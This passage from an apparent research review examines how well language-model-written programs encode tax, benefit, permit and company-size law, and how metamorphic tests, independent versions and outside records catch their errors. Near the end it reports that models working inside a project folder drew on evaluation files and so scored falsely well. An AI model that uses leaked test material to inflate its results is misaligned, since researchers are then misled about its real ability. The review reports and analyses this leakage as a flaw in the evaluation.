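| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | Not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Writing a program was not always better than calculating each return. Claude Opus 5.5's first program scored lower than the same model did with web search, and the score reached 95% only after the model got feedback from running the program. General debugging worked better than the paper's own method, cell-by-cell repair, for both Claude models and for Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Cell-by-cell repair helped most with GPT-5.5, which made little progress without it.

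### How many returns the percentages stand for

Han and colleagues report 51 test returns, but 95% of 51 is not a whole number. All the percentages for programs in the table are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 returns. Those in the first column are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 returns. So the paper's main comparison, 66% without a program against 100% with one, may use two different sets of returns.

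On 40 returns, GPT-6's first program got 38 right, Claude Opus 5.5's got 21 and Claude Fable 5.1's got 22. General debugging then got four more returns right than cell-by-cell repair for Opus and eight more for Fable. The four-return difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper's results for tax year 2024 do fit 51 returns, but they show a different effect from debugging. General debugging lowered GPT-6's score from all 51 returns correct to 44, and Opus's from 47 to 39. The models had at most two worked returns for each form, so they may have changed correct code to match those few examples. Cell-by-cell repair did not change either model's score.

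After cell-by-cell repair, GPT-5.5's 2024 program filled in 91% of cells correctly but got only 18 of the 51 returns right. The main reason was a single function, the one for the refund, which was wrong for every taxpayer who was due a refund.

### What 51 correct returns can rule out

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, after 51 returns without an error. For 40 returns, the limit is 7.5%. At a 6% failure rate, a tax agency with a million returns would get 60,000 wrong.

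Even this limit depends on the test returns being a random sample of real ones, but Column Tax's analysts made them up to represent fairly simple situations. Bock and colleagues describe all 51 as federal returns for people in states without an income tax, whereas Han and colleagues write that some are state returns. If Bock and colleagues are right, the test did not check the forms for California, New York or any of the other states among the 26.

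More varied returns are harder, at least for models that work without a program. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, has 55 cases that cover 63 tax issues. Claude Opus 5.5 most often filed them without a mistake in any checked field, doing so 64% of the time. Its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was about five times its average. The benchmark tests agents that fill in returns, but its cases could also test generated programs. The expected answers come from 3,142 small rules, and an accountant checked each rule against the official source it cites.

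The 51 returns also ran about 73% of the branches in the tax programs, so errors in the other 27% could not affect the result. The worked returns used in the repair step ran only 44%. For example, if a program failed to reduce the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes for incomes above $500,000, neither the repair step nor the final test would reveal the mistake unless its returns included one with an income above that amount.

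Han and colleagues used formal proof to look for such hidden errors. They picked 50 cells at random and had Claude Code try to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's function always gives the same result as a reference function. Claude Code succeeded for 43 cells and found inputs on which the two functions differed for the other seven. Opus was wrong in six of those seven. On Virginia's tax form, for example, its program searched for the spouse's date of birth under a label that lacked the final colon, so it found nothing and never counted a spouse as 65 or over.

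Opus's repaired programs got about 98% of cells right on the test returns, but 12% of the sampled functions were wrong for some input. The sample had only 50 cells, so the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. Even so, the comparison suggests that a program can do very well on a few dozen returns and still contain many errors that affect only some taxpayers.

In the seventh case, the reference function was wrong. It used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers, but the official instructions give $200,000. The model had followed the instructions. If a worked return had contained the same mistake, the repair step would have prompted the model to replace its correct function with a wrong one.

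The repair step also used some information about the final test. Its prompt includes a hint that the reference code rounds to whole dollars only when the input comes from TaxCalcBench. The hint gives away no answers, but it is useful because a return can fail over a few cents. GPT-6's first program for 2024 is cleaner evidence because it got all 51 returns right before any repair.

### Official instructions and the law behind them

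Han and colleagues chose tax forms because they are "closest to software, permitting mechanical translation". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has already interpreted the statute and turned most of it into short calculations.

In Bock and colleagues' tests, models often calculated tax by applying the published rates to a person's income. For someone who files as head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, this means 10% of the first $16,550 and 12% of the remaining $9,450, or $2,789. But the instructions require anyone with a taxable income under $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. A programmer who knew only the rates would therefore get the tax wrong.

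The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether models can interpret a statute. If the IRS misread the law in its instructions, a program that followed them perfectly would be wrong, and so would any test return based on them. Worked returns are also easier to find for an established tax than for a new benefit. Bock and colleagues point out that even income tax has no official answer key, so every software company has to work out the expected results itself.

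In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) started from the statute instead. They used nine sections of the federal tax code, which earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguities, and 100 invented taxpayers. For each taxpayer, the model wrote a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, that contained both the tax rules and the person's circumstances.

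| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3, two programs that must agree | 65 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-5, one program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, two programs that must agree | 31 | 5 | 64 |

"No answer" means that a program failed to run properly or that the two programs disagreed. An office could send those cases to a caseworker, so they do less harm than wrong answers. Among the single programs that produced an answer, 17% of o3's and 20% of GPT-5's were wrong. Both models are older than the ones in Han and colleagues' table and had no worked returns to use in repairing their programs, so the statute alone does not explain the difference in results.

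The pairs of programs show roughly how often a model repeats its own mistakes. Requiring o3's paired programs to agree reduced the wrong answers from 15 to 9, so when one program was wrong, the second gave the same wrong amount about 60% of the time. For GPT-5, the share was about 40%, partly because many of its programs did not run. These figures are the closest thing so far to an estimate of s, the share of a coder's misreadings that a checker repeats. But they come from very few cases, and some of the repeated mistakes may be coding errors rather than misreadings.

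The period during which a rule applies is another common source of trouble in legislation. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, had models translate French legal texts into Catala, the language that places code next to the law. In one example about housing benefits, the reference code applies from January to the end of September 2023, but the code from Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open-weight model, applies until the end of December.

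The two versions are otherwise very similar. The study graded code by its similarity to the reference because few tests were available, but a similarity score barely changes when one date is wrong, even though the mistake could affect every claim for three months. Running the code might reveal the mistake. If another amount replaced the old one in October, both rules would apply at once, and Catala could report the conflict.

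### Permit rules in the Netherlands

Graus compared generated code with sets of linked tables, called decision models, that a Dutch government website already uses to tell people whether a planned activity needs a permit. GPT-5.1 received the relevant legal text and one example of a finished decision model, and wrote a new one. Graus could test 58 of the 95 decision models by running the old and new versions on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in all. On average, the two versions gave the same result for 51% to 53% of the combinations.

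This is far below the scores for tax forms, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Graus turned off GPT-5.1's reasoning mode, and the model could not run its code and correct it. It also worked from articles of law, without official instructions that break the decision into steps.

The 51% to 53% comes from versions of the experiment in which GPT-5.1 got a lot of help from a list of the existing decision model's inputs and possible outputs. Without the list, it made up its own inputs, about one and a half times as many as the original had, so Graus could not run its version and the original on the same cases.

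Such a list already contains part of the interpretation. One of the decision models determines whether the owner of a wind turbine must notify the authorities before building it. Its four inputs are whether the turbine generates electricity, whether its rotor is more than two metres across, whether it belongs to a wind farm of at least three turbines, and whether it stands in the North Sea. Someone who knew the law had to decide which facts matter, so Graus would leave the list to legal experts. For SNAP, a list that included each person's age and family relationships would give a model a chance of handling the case of Leo, the 20-year-old who lives with his parents.

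The average does not show the large differences between attempts. GPT-5.1 tried each task five times, with a different example each time. For 19 of the 58 decision models, at least one attempt matched the original on every combination. But an agency coding a new rule has no original to compare with, so it would not know which attempt to keep.

Some of the disagreement also comes from oddities in the originals. Of the 24 decision models in the test that determine which legal requirement applies, 17 contain a placeholder that is always false. Excluding those 17 raises the group's average agreement from 43% to 57%.

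A reviewer can't tell from the structure of a generated version whether it gives the same answers as the original. For a decision model about wind turbine noise, GPT-5.1 produced a structure much like the original's, but the two gave the same answer for only 30% of combinations. For a decision model about alarm systems, GPT-5.1 replaced nine decision steps with two, and the answers matched for every combination because the original included steps that didn't affect the answer.

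A high rate of agreement can be misleading, because Graus gave every combination of inputs the same weight. The four yes-or-no questions about wind turbines have 16 combinations of answers. The duty to notify applies to only one, in which the turbine generates electricity, has a large rotor, is not part of a wind farm and is not in the North Sea. A program that never required notification would agree with the original on 15 of the 16 combinations, or 94%, but would be wrong about every turbine that the duty covers.

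## Tests that compare related cases or independent programs

Graus could compare GPT-5.1's work with decision models that the Dutch government already used. Without such a standard, testers can still find errors by comparing a program's results for people with related cases, or by comparing the results of separately written programs for the same person.

### Taxpayers who differ in one respect

American tax law gives blind people a larger deduction. A tester may not know what a particular blind taxpayer owes, but knows it can't be more than an otherwise identical sighted taxpayer owes. If a program charges the blind taxpayer more, it is wrong. This kind of check is called metamorphic testing, and the rule relating the two tax bills is a metamorphic relation. Each test runs the program on an invented person and on a copy with one detail changed, so a computer can generate thousands of tests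 without anyone calculating a tax bill.

In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) tried this on OpenTaxSolver, the free program that later supplied worked returns for Han and colleagues' tax experiment. With help from tax experts, they derived 16 relations from official tax publications. They then tested the program's versions for tax years 2018 to 2021, running a random search for 15 minutes per relation. The search favoured cases that came close to breaking the relation.

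The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test. The 2020 version broke seven of the 16 relations, and the 2021 version broke six. The table shows how many tests failed, averaged over ten runs.

| Relation | Failures, 2020 version | Failures, 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| A spouse who files separately gains nothing by claiming the earned income credit (2020 law) | 16,381 of 19,936 | 0 of 32,343, under a new relation |
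| A couple above the income limit gains nothing by claiming that credit | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
| A spouse who files separately gains nothing by claiming the education credit | 15,744 of 19,596 | 15,886 of 16,989 |
| A couple with $180,000 or more gains nothing by claiming the education credit | 18,166 of 18,193 | 16,494 of 16,528 |
| For a couple with up to $160,000, a larger education credit never reduces the refund | 33 of 18,096 | 33 of 16,492 |
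| Medical costs below 7.5% of income don't change the tax | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |
| A couple whose itemised deductions exceed the standard one loses nothing by itemising | 10 of 36,235 | 8 of 32,363 |

The tests varied the amount of credit that a taxpayer claimed, so the thousands of failures involving credits suggest that the program accepted the amount without checking whether the taxpayer was entitled to it. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suspect that the medical failures came from the 2020 version's new option to itemise deductions. They attribute the rare failures for couples to rounding when the refund is close to zero.

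These counts are not error rates for real taxpayers, because the people were invented and the search was designed to find failures. For most of the broken relations, the search found the first failure in less than a tenth of a second, and the slowest took about 70 seconds.

The zero for the earned income credit in 2021 came from a weaker test. The law had changed to let spouses who file separately claim the credit, so the researchers replaced the original relation with one that required only that claiming the credit not reduce the refund. The program passed without any correction, but it would also have passed if it gave the credit to a separate filer who failed some other condition, such as the income limit.

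### Relations written by language models

Experts wrote those 16 relations by hand. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) gave this job to a language model in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, a paper for the ICSE 2026 software engineering conference. Their system, Synedrion, has five agents. A "tax expert" turns the official tax publications into structured data and a description of each function. Two "coders" write the functions under the supervision of a "senior coder". The fifth agent writes tests that compare related taxpayers and sends failures back for repair.

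The hardest of six tasks was to calculate tax on retirement and pension payments. The researchers had each setup write ten programs and ran them on test cases taken from a reference program they had written by hand. The table shows the share of cases that each setup's worst program got right.

| Model | Alone, with step-by-step prompts | Agents without metamorphic tests | With tests on pairs of taxpayers | With tests on rates of change |
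|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 78% | 86% | 93% |

The abstract compares the 45% for GPT-4o-mini's agents with the 9% to 15% for the two larger models working alone. Those agents didn't use metamorphic testing, the paper's main subject, so the gain came from dividing up the work. Adding the tests raised the worst result by another 15 to 24 points. Writing code and tests for the hardest task used about 450,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with 111,000 for the code alone.

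All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. Even at 93%, a program got 7% of the cases wrong, and the researchers could tell only because they had the reference program.

Both models and researchers can also get the relations wrong. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues write that a blind taxpayer must owe no more than a sighted one, but their formula requires the blind taxpayer to owe strictly less. A correct program would fail that test when both taxpayers earn too little to owe any tax.

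### A flat tax that passes

Comparing two taxpayers can miss a large error, as an example from the same paper shows. A single person pays 10% on taxable income up to $11,600 and 12% on income from there up to $47,150. On $20,000, the tax is $1,160 on the first part and $1,008 on the remaining $8,400, or $2,168 in all. A faulty program that charges a flat 12% gives $2,400. Its tax still rises with income, so it passes a test that checks whether a person with a higher income owes at least as much as a person with a lower one.

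Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore compare rates of change. Let T(x) be the tax on an income of x, and take three incomes a < b < c in the 12% bracket. Their relation is

|(T(b) − T(a)) / (b − a) − (T(c) − T(a)) / (c − a)| < 0.12.

This test doesn't reject a flat tax, although the paper says it does. Under a flat 12% tax, both fractions are 0.12, so their difference is zero and the program passes. A stricter variant in the paper, which requires the two rates to be about equal, also accepts the flat tax. Within this bracket, the correct tax is 0.12x − 232 and the flat tax is 0.12x, and the constant $232 cancels when one tax bill is subtracted from another calculated with the same formula.

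A relation that rejects the flat tax has to use incomes on both sides of $11,600. For a < b ≤ 11,600 ≤ c < d ≤ 47,150, it could be

(T(b) − T(a)) / (b − a) < (T(d) − T(c)) / (d − c).

In other words, extra income above the boundary must bear a higher rate than extra income below it. Here are the results for three programs:

| Program | Tax on $10,000 | Tax on $11,000 | Tax on $12,000 | Tax on $13,000 | Rates below and above | Result |
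|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,208 | $1,328 | 10%, 12% | Passes |
| Flat 12% | $1,200 | $1,320 | $1,440 | $1,560 | 12%, 12% | Fails |
| Highest rate on all income | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,440 | $1,560 | 10%, 12% | Passes |

Synedrion's agents also use a test of this kind, so the mistake in the printed formula probably did little harm. In one example, they compare incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. The middle figure is the boundary between the 12% and 22% brackets in an earlier year. The average tax rate on income between $35,000 and $48,000 must be higher than the rate between $35,000 and $40,525. A correct program gives about 17.8% and 12%. A program that applies a flat tax fails the test because the two rates are equal.

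The last program in the table applies the rate for a person's highest bracket to their whole income. The researchers saw a language model make this mistake, yet the program passes both their test and the one above. In their example, it would give an average rate of about 49%, which is more than 12%. The program fails a simpler test, which checks that an extra $100 of income never adds more than $100 of tax. When income rises from $11,550 to $11,650, its tax jumps from $1,155 to $1,398.

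Each relation therefore rules out some errors and misses others. A program with rates of 9% and 13% would pass all of these tests. A tester could require exactly 10% and 12%, but that amounts to writing down the expected answers, which takes the same knowledge of the law as an ordinary test.

### Relations that enforce a misreading

Under the household rule, if two unrelated flatmates buy and cook their food separately, a change in one's income must not affect the other's result. Testing this relation reveals the error in the SNAP program. The program approves Maya, who earns $1,500, when Tom earns nothing, because their total is under the $2,345 limit for two people, but it rejects her when Tom earns $3,000. These results show that the program is wrong, even if nobody has worked out whether Maya qualifies.

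A tester who thinks that everyone at an address is one household would write a different relation, requiring the result to stay the same when income moves from one resident to another, since the total doesn't change. The faulty program passes this test for every pair of incomes. A correct program fails it, because it approves Maya when she earns $1,500 and Tom earns $3,000, but refuses her when she earns $2,000 and he earns $2,500. If a model changed the correct program until the test passed, it would put the misreading back.

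A relation that is only partly right can also fail a correct program and pass a faulty one. Suppose the tester forgets the word "unrelated" and applies the first relation to anyone who cooks separately. Leo, who is 20 and earns $1,000, belongs to his parents' household even if he cooks separately. The family of three is under its limit of $2,960 if his parents earn $1,500, and over it if they earn $3,500. A correct program's answer for Leo therefore changes with his parents' income and breaks the relation, while the program that lacks the exception for people under 22 passes.

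A test based on outdated law can fail a correct program, just as a test based on a misreading of the law can. For 2020, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues required that couples with incomes above $56,844 gain nothing from the earned income credit. They raised the limit to $57,414 for 2021. If they hadn't, a correct program would have failed the 2021 test whenever it gave the credit to an eligible couple with an income of $57,000.

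In Synedrion, the same model can read the tax publication to write both the code and the tests, so the same misreading can affect both. Relations are most useful when they come from someone who knows the law, and people may find them easier to supply than exact answers. For example, a benefits lawyer can say at once that Tom's income shouldn't affect the result for Maya.

### Separately written programs

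The other method needs a second program for the same rule. Engineers first proposed it to make critical systems more reliable, by having several teams each write their own version of a program and using the answer that most versions gave. Some also argued that it would make testing cheaper, since testers could assume that an answer was right whenever two programs agreed. Both ideas depend on the programs rarely making the same mistake.

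*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

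Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed in 1,255 of the cases, and eight failed in two of them. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases where two or more failed.

One shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. From one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction, at an angle of 0 degrees, or in opposite directions, at 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They don't blame the specification, which an earlier project had used and which they had revised. They also caution that the result applies to one small program and doesn't prove that multiple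 versions are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In 429 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by different companies' agents.

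Combining programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three and took the majority answer, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

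These programs implemented a precise specification about geometry, so most of the failures came from coding errors or gaps in mathematical knowledge. Different readers can more easily misunderstand a regulation in the same way, and models can share gaps in their knowledge of obscure rules, as Zietsman's review experiments showed.

### Comparisons with French official systems

An existing official program can serve as the second version. The French tax authority calculates income tax with about 92,000 lines of rules in M, a language it designed in 1990. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) built a replacement for the software that translates these rules into a working program. They had no full description of the language, so they entered test cases by hand into the authority's online simulator and adjusted their version until the results matched.

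Working out how M behaves took more than a year. For example, M treats a blank box on the tax form differently from a zero, and its rounding function adds 0.50005 where most programmers would add 0.5. The finished system, Mlang, passed all of the tax authority's private tests, and the authority began preparing to adopt it.

This is good evidence that Mlang translates the rules correctly. But Mlang runs the authority's own rules, so any misreading of the law in those rules would affect both systems. Merigoux and colleagues wanted to reproduce the official calculation, and this is the right test for that.

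*Catala* instead describes a French family benefits program written from the law. Its developers coded the whole calculation, which draws on 27 articles of the Social Security Code, and compared the results with the government's benefits simulator. They found no differences in the cases they tried. The simulator couldn't handle children in the care of social services, so they looked at its source code, which is part of the open-source project OpenFisca.

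Reading that code revealed an error that the comparison had missed. Under article L755-12, the income cap doesn't apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories, but OpenFisca applied it anyway. Its maintainers fixed the error after the researchers reported it. The comparison presumably missed it because the test cases didn't include a high-earning family of this kind, for which the two programs would have given different results.

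### Finding the disagreements with a solver

A solver, like the one that Dafny uses to check proofs, can look for such cases automatically. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) illustrates this with an invented law that lets an organisation keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The two grounds listed are that the retention period has expired and that the person has asked for deletion. The wording leaves unclear whether one ground is enough or both must apply.

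Let B mean that there is a legal basis, P that the period has expired and E that the person has requested erasure. Two programs could then decide whether the organisation may keep the data as follows:

- Program 1: B and not (P or E)
- Program 2: B and not (P and E)

The solver looks for values of B, P and E on which the programs disagree, and finds that they do when there is a legal basis and exactly one ground applies. A language model then turns this into a case that a lawyer can answer without knowing formal logic. A hospital has a legal basis for holding a patient's records, the retention period expired last month, and the patient has not asked for deletion. May the hospital keep the records?

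Vernie and Grabmair had nine models each formalise ten provisions of EU law, which gave 360 pairs of versions to compare. In 304 pairs, the versions shared enough concepts for a useful comparison, and about half of those pairs disagreed on at least one case. Versions with a similar structure were no more likely to agree. Some pairs differed in tens of thousands of ways, so the researchers grouped the differences by cause and picked 148 representative cases.

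One case concerned the EU's AI Act, which prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as facial geometry, to infer a person's race. An exception covers the labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". For a company selling such a system to the police, four models' versions prohibited the system and four allowed it. The versions differed on whether the police exception also requires lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree about how to read the clause, so the comparison found a real legal dispute.

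In another case, one program was plainly wrong. EU consumer law protects people against unfair contract terms they had no chance to negotiate, and the seller has to prove that a standard term was negotiated. In the test case, a gym manager makes up a clause during a sign-up meeting and later can't prove that the customer negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's program found the clause fair because nobody had drafted it in advance. Claude Opus 4.6's and GLM-5.1's programs found it unfair, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

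But the Kimi and GLM versions also shared a mistake. Both defined a term that was not negotiated as one drafted in advance, whereas under the law that is only one case in which a term always counts as not negotiated. Comparing the two versions could never reveal this mistake, because the solver finds only differences between them.

The method has not yet had a proper trial with experts. No outside lawyers judged the cases, and the models received each provision without the definitions and guidance around it. Language models also matched the concepts and wrote the scenarios, so an apparent disagreement may result from a bad match or a misleading description. An agency could avoid the matching step by giving all the models the same list of inputs, much as Graus did with GPT-5.1.

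### How much agreement is worth

When two programs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right, because both programs may contain the same mistake.

Suppose two programs each misread 100 of 1,000 clauses, and the second repeats 60 of the first's misreadings. They then differ on 80 clauses, and an expert who checks those will find an error in each. The programs agree on the other 920 clauses, but both are wrong about 60 of them, so agreement reduces the chance of a misreading only from 10% to 6.5%. If the programs had made their mistakes independently, they would share only about 10, and 1.2% of the clauses on which they agree would be wrong. Both calculations assume that the tests expose every difference between the programs, but the tests in the French benefits comparison did not.

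Giving the disagreements to a lawyer is safer than taking a majority vote, which would have been a tie on the AI Act. This takes the lawyer much less time than working out answers for every case, and the lawyer may find that the law itself is unclear. But a lawyer who sees only disagreements will miss the 60 misreadings that the programs shared, so the lawyer should also check some cases where all the programs agree.

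## Generated rules graded against outside records

In most of the experiments so far, the expected answers came from one person's reading of the rule, and that person could have misread it in the same way as the coder. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, instead used companies' statements about themselves. South Korean law gives benefits to small and medium enterprises (SMEs), and every listed company states in its annual report whether it is one. Bae collected 10,901 of these disclosures from 1,677 companies, covering the financial years 2015 to 2023, and compared them with the answers given by a hand-written program and by programs that four language models wrote.

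### What counts as a small company in Korea

A company is an SME if its average revenue over three years is within the limit for its industry, its total assets are under 500 billion won, and it is independent of larger companies. A company that outgrows these limits keeps its SME status for a three-year grace period, but only once. The status brings tax relief, cheaper finance and an advantage in public procurement, so banks and agencies also need to know which companies had it on a given date.

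The revenue test dates from 2015. Before then, a manufacturer met the size requirement if it had fewer than 300 permanent workers or less than 8 billion won in capital, according to Gyeonggi Province's *What is the definition of a small-medium enterprise?* The Korean government's *기업 성장사다리 촉진을 위한 중소기업 범위기준 개편안* (2025), a plan for revising the limits, explains that the old test encouraged companies to stay small. The new test set revenue ceilings of 40 to 150 billion won for 44 industries.

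Some companies that had passed the old test exceeded the new ceilings. The decree that introduced the ceilings let these companies remain SMEs until 31 March 2018 through a transitional provision, which preserves an earlier legal position for a time after the law changes. Korean drafters put such provisions in "addenda" after the main text because many apply only for a limited period or to particular people, as the Ministry of Government Legislation's *부칙 규정* explains. The official website prints every past addendum below the current text, including expired ones, so readers have to work out which still apply.

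### A manufacturer over the new ceiling

Suppose Miru, an invented maker of machine parts, has 250 workers and earns 120 billion won every year, and the ceiling for its industry is 100 billion. A programmer who had read only the main text might write this size test:

```python
def is_sme(revenue: float, ceiling: float, assets: float) -> bool:
    # all amounts in billions of won
    return revenue <= ceiling and assets < 500
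```

The function returns false for Miru in March 2017. It should return true, because Miru was an SME under the old test and the addendum protects it for another year. The same programmer would probably also write tests that treat false as correct.

Bae's hand-written program shows how much such an omission matters. Without the addendum, it matched 83% to 86% of the disclosures each year from 2015 to 2017. After Bae added the addendum and the limit of one grace period per company, it matched 89% to 90%. Over all nine years, the full program matched 89.1%. Companies reported being SMEs in about 66% of the disclosures, so a program that always answered yes would match 66%.

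Using the wrong year's ceilings had less effect. When Bae applied the higher 2025 ceilings to all earlier years, this changed only 3.5% of the size decisions, and agreement with the disclosures stayed almost the same. An agency could therefore update every amount on time and still miss the change that affects more of its decisions.

A program can have the correct new ceilings and still apply them too early. In August 2025, the government raised the highest ceiling to 180 billion won, as Asia Business Daily's *SME Sales Threshold Revised After 10 Years* reports. Bae found 44 companies with revenue between their old and new ceilings, and none of them became an SME in its next annual report. Another article of the decree had already fixed their status under the old ceilings for the year from April 2025. A program that switched to the new ceilings as soon as they took effect could have misclassified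 all 44.

### Two readings of one sentence

In Bae's translation of the addendum, companies that keep their status under it also "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the article that grants the grace period. This could mean that Miru can't use its grace period while the addendum protects its status, but gets three more years from April 2018. It could also mean that Miru never gets a grace period.

| Miru's report filed in | Main text's size test only | Addendum, then a grace period | Addendum, no grace period |
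|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Not an SME | SME | SME |
| March 2018 | Not an SME | SME | SME |
| March 2019 | Not an SME | SME | Not an SME |
| March 2021 | Not an SME | SME | Not an SME |
| March 2022 | Not an SME | Not an SME | Not an SME |

Bae found no court decision or official guidance on whether a grace period applies, and wrote the program as if none does. The two readings give different answers for 189 firm-years (one company's report for one year) from 78 companies. The disclosures match Bae's reading in 130 firm-years and the other reading in 59. Counted by company, 51 mostly match Bae's reading, 26 mostly match the other, and one is tied.

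The wording of the reports also supports Bae's reading. Six companies say when their status ended, and all six dates or descriptions fit the reading without a grace period. Nine companies did call themselves SMEs in all three disputed years, but none mentioned a grace period or the addendum, and eight repeated their sentence from the 2017 report word for word. A company that says it is not an SME gives up benefits, so it has probably thought about the question, while a company that copies last year's sentence may not have.

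But companies did not follow either reading consistently. Each reading implies a sudden drop in the share of protected companies that called themselves SMEs, but the share fell gradually between 2017 and 2021. And if a court adopted the other reading, the 130 disclosures would be wrong no matter how many companies had agreed. The disclosures are evidence of how companies applied the provision, and any inference from them about what it means should be cautious.

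The 130 to 59 split also depends on accurate data. Before 2021, most companies stated their status in ordinary prose, and Bae used a script to extract it. An audit found that the script had misread about 2% of the reports. Correcting these errors hardly changed the program's overall agreement, which went from 89.2% to 89.1%, but it moved the split between the two readings from an almost even 104–113 to 130–59, because the errors were concentrated in the few reports that mattered for this question. Bae then checked all 189 by hand and could decide 170, of which 111 matched the reading without a grace period. A second person who had not seen Bae's answers got 110.

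### Programs by language models

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B each wrote Python functions from several selections of the law. A search tool made the fullest selection by starting with the article that defines an SME, following its references to the decree and the table of ceilings, and adding addenda that might still apply. A simpler selection always contained the same three provisions in the version for the right date, without the addenda. The table gives Gemini's average results.

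| Legal text supplied | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Bae's selection | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Three fixed provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Current law, used for every year | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The best functions look almost perfect when graded against Bae's program, but much less accurate when graded against the disclosures. Grading against the disclosures also reduces the lead of Bae's selection over the three fixed provisions from 2.1 percentage points to 0.6.

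Some of this reduction is simple arithmetic. A company either is an SME or isn't, so when two programs disagree about it, exactly one of them matches its disclosure. Bae's program matches the disclosures with probability p = 0.891. Suppose function A agrees with Bae's program about a company and function B does not. If this is a typical case, A matches the disclosure with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. On average, A's advantage over B is therefore only

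p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 ≈ 0.78

as large when measured against the disclosures. A lead of 2.1 points should shrink to about 1.6.

The lead of Bae's selection shrank to 0.6 points because the functions often differed in cases where Bae's program did not match the disclosures. In the 89% of cases where the program did match, Bae's selection led by 1.5 points. In the other 11%, its functions agreed with the program 6.8 points more often, and each such agreement was a mismatch with the disclosures. The overall lead is therefore 0.89 × 1.5 − 0.11 × 6.8, or about 0.6 points.

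Difficult cases partly explain the pattern. When a company's revenue was within 20% of its ceiling, for example, Bae's program matched only 77% of the disclosures. But the pattern remained when Bae compared cases of similar difficulty. Bae infers that the fuller selection partly helped the models reproduce the author's reading, including its mistakes. This assumes the disclosures are right in those cases. If a company misreported its status, a function that contradicted the report may have applied the law correctly, and the lead of 0.6 points is too low.

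Bae did this analysis after seeing some of the results. The comparison planned beforehand found no selection that was better across the models. It compared Bae's selection with the three fixed provisions in 14 tests, which covered different years, groups of companies and standards of comparison. Bae's selection was clearly better for no more than two of the four models in any test, and it was never clearly better for Gemini.

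For some models, though, the missing addendum made a large difference. Among the companies that the addendum protected, Claude Opus 5.5's functions for 2015 matched 93.5% of the disclosures with Bae's selection but 34.8% with the fixed provisions. Gemini did much better than Claude without the addendum because the list of inputs included whether the company had been an SME before 2015. Most of its functions used this input to start a grace period in 2015. Miru would then get the right answer until 2018 for the wrong legal reason, and tests on those years could not have revealed the error. When Bae removed the input, Gemini's fixed-provision functions matched 51% of the protected companies' disclosures, down from 78%. As with Graus's permit rules, the list of inputs had revealed part of the interpretation.

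Bae also discarded a first round of results because the models had worked inside the project's folder. Of the 78 logs, 33 contained references to files used in the evaluation. On a set of sample questions, Gemini had given the correct revenue ceiling every time without any legal text, but it was correct only 60% of the time after Bae moved it to a separate folder.

### Why one answer in nine differed

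Bae's own program disagreed with 1,183 disclosures. To find out why, Bae drew a sample of 60. Corrections to the data resolved eight, and Bae sorted the rest by likely cause, weighting them to represent the full set:

- About 32% were companies under the ceiling that said they were not SMEs, probably because they belonged to larger groups. The program leaves out the independence test.
- Another 27% had probably used their one grace period before the data began.
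- In 15%, the program matched the disclosure if it used the company's own revenue instead of its group's.
- Another 15% called themselves SMEs despite revenue over the ceiling, for no visible reason.
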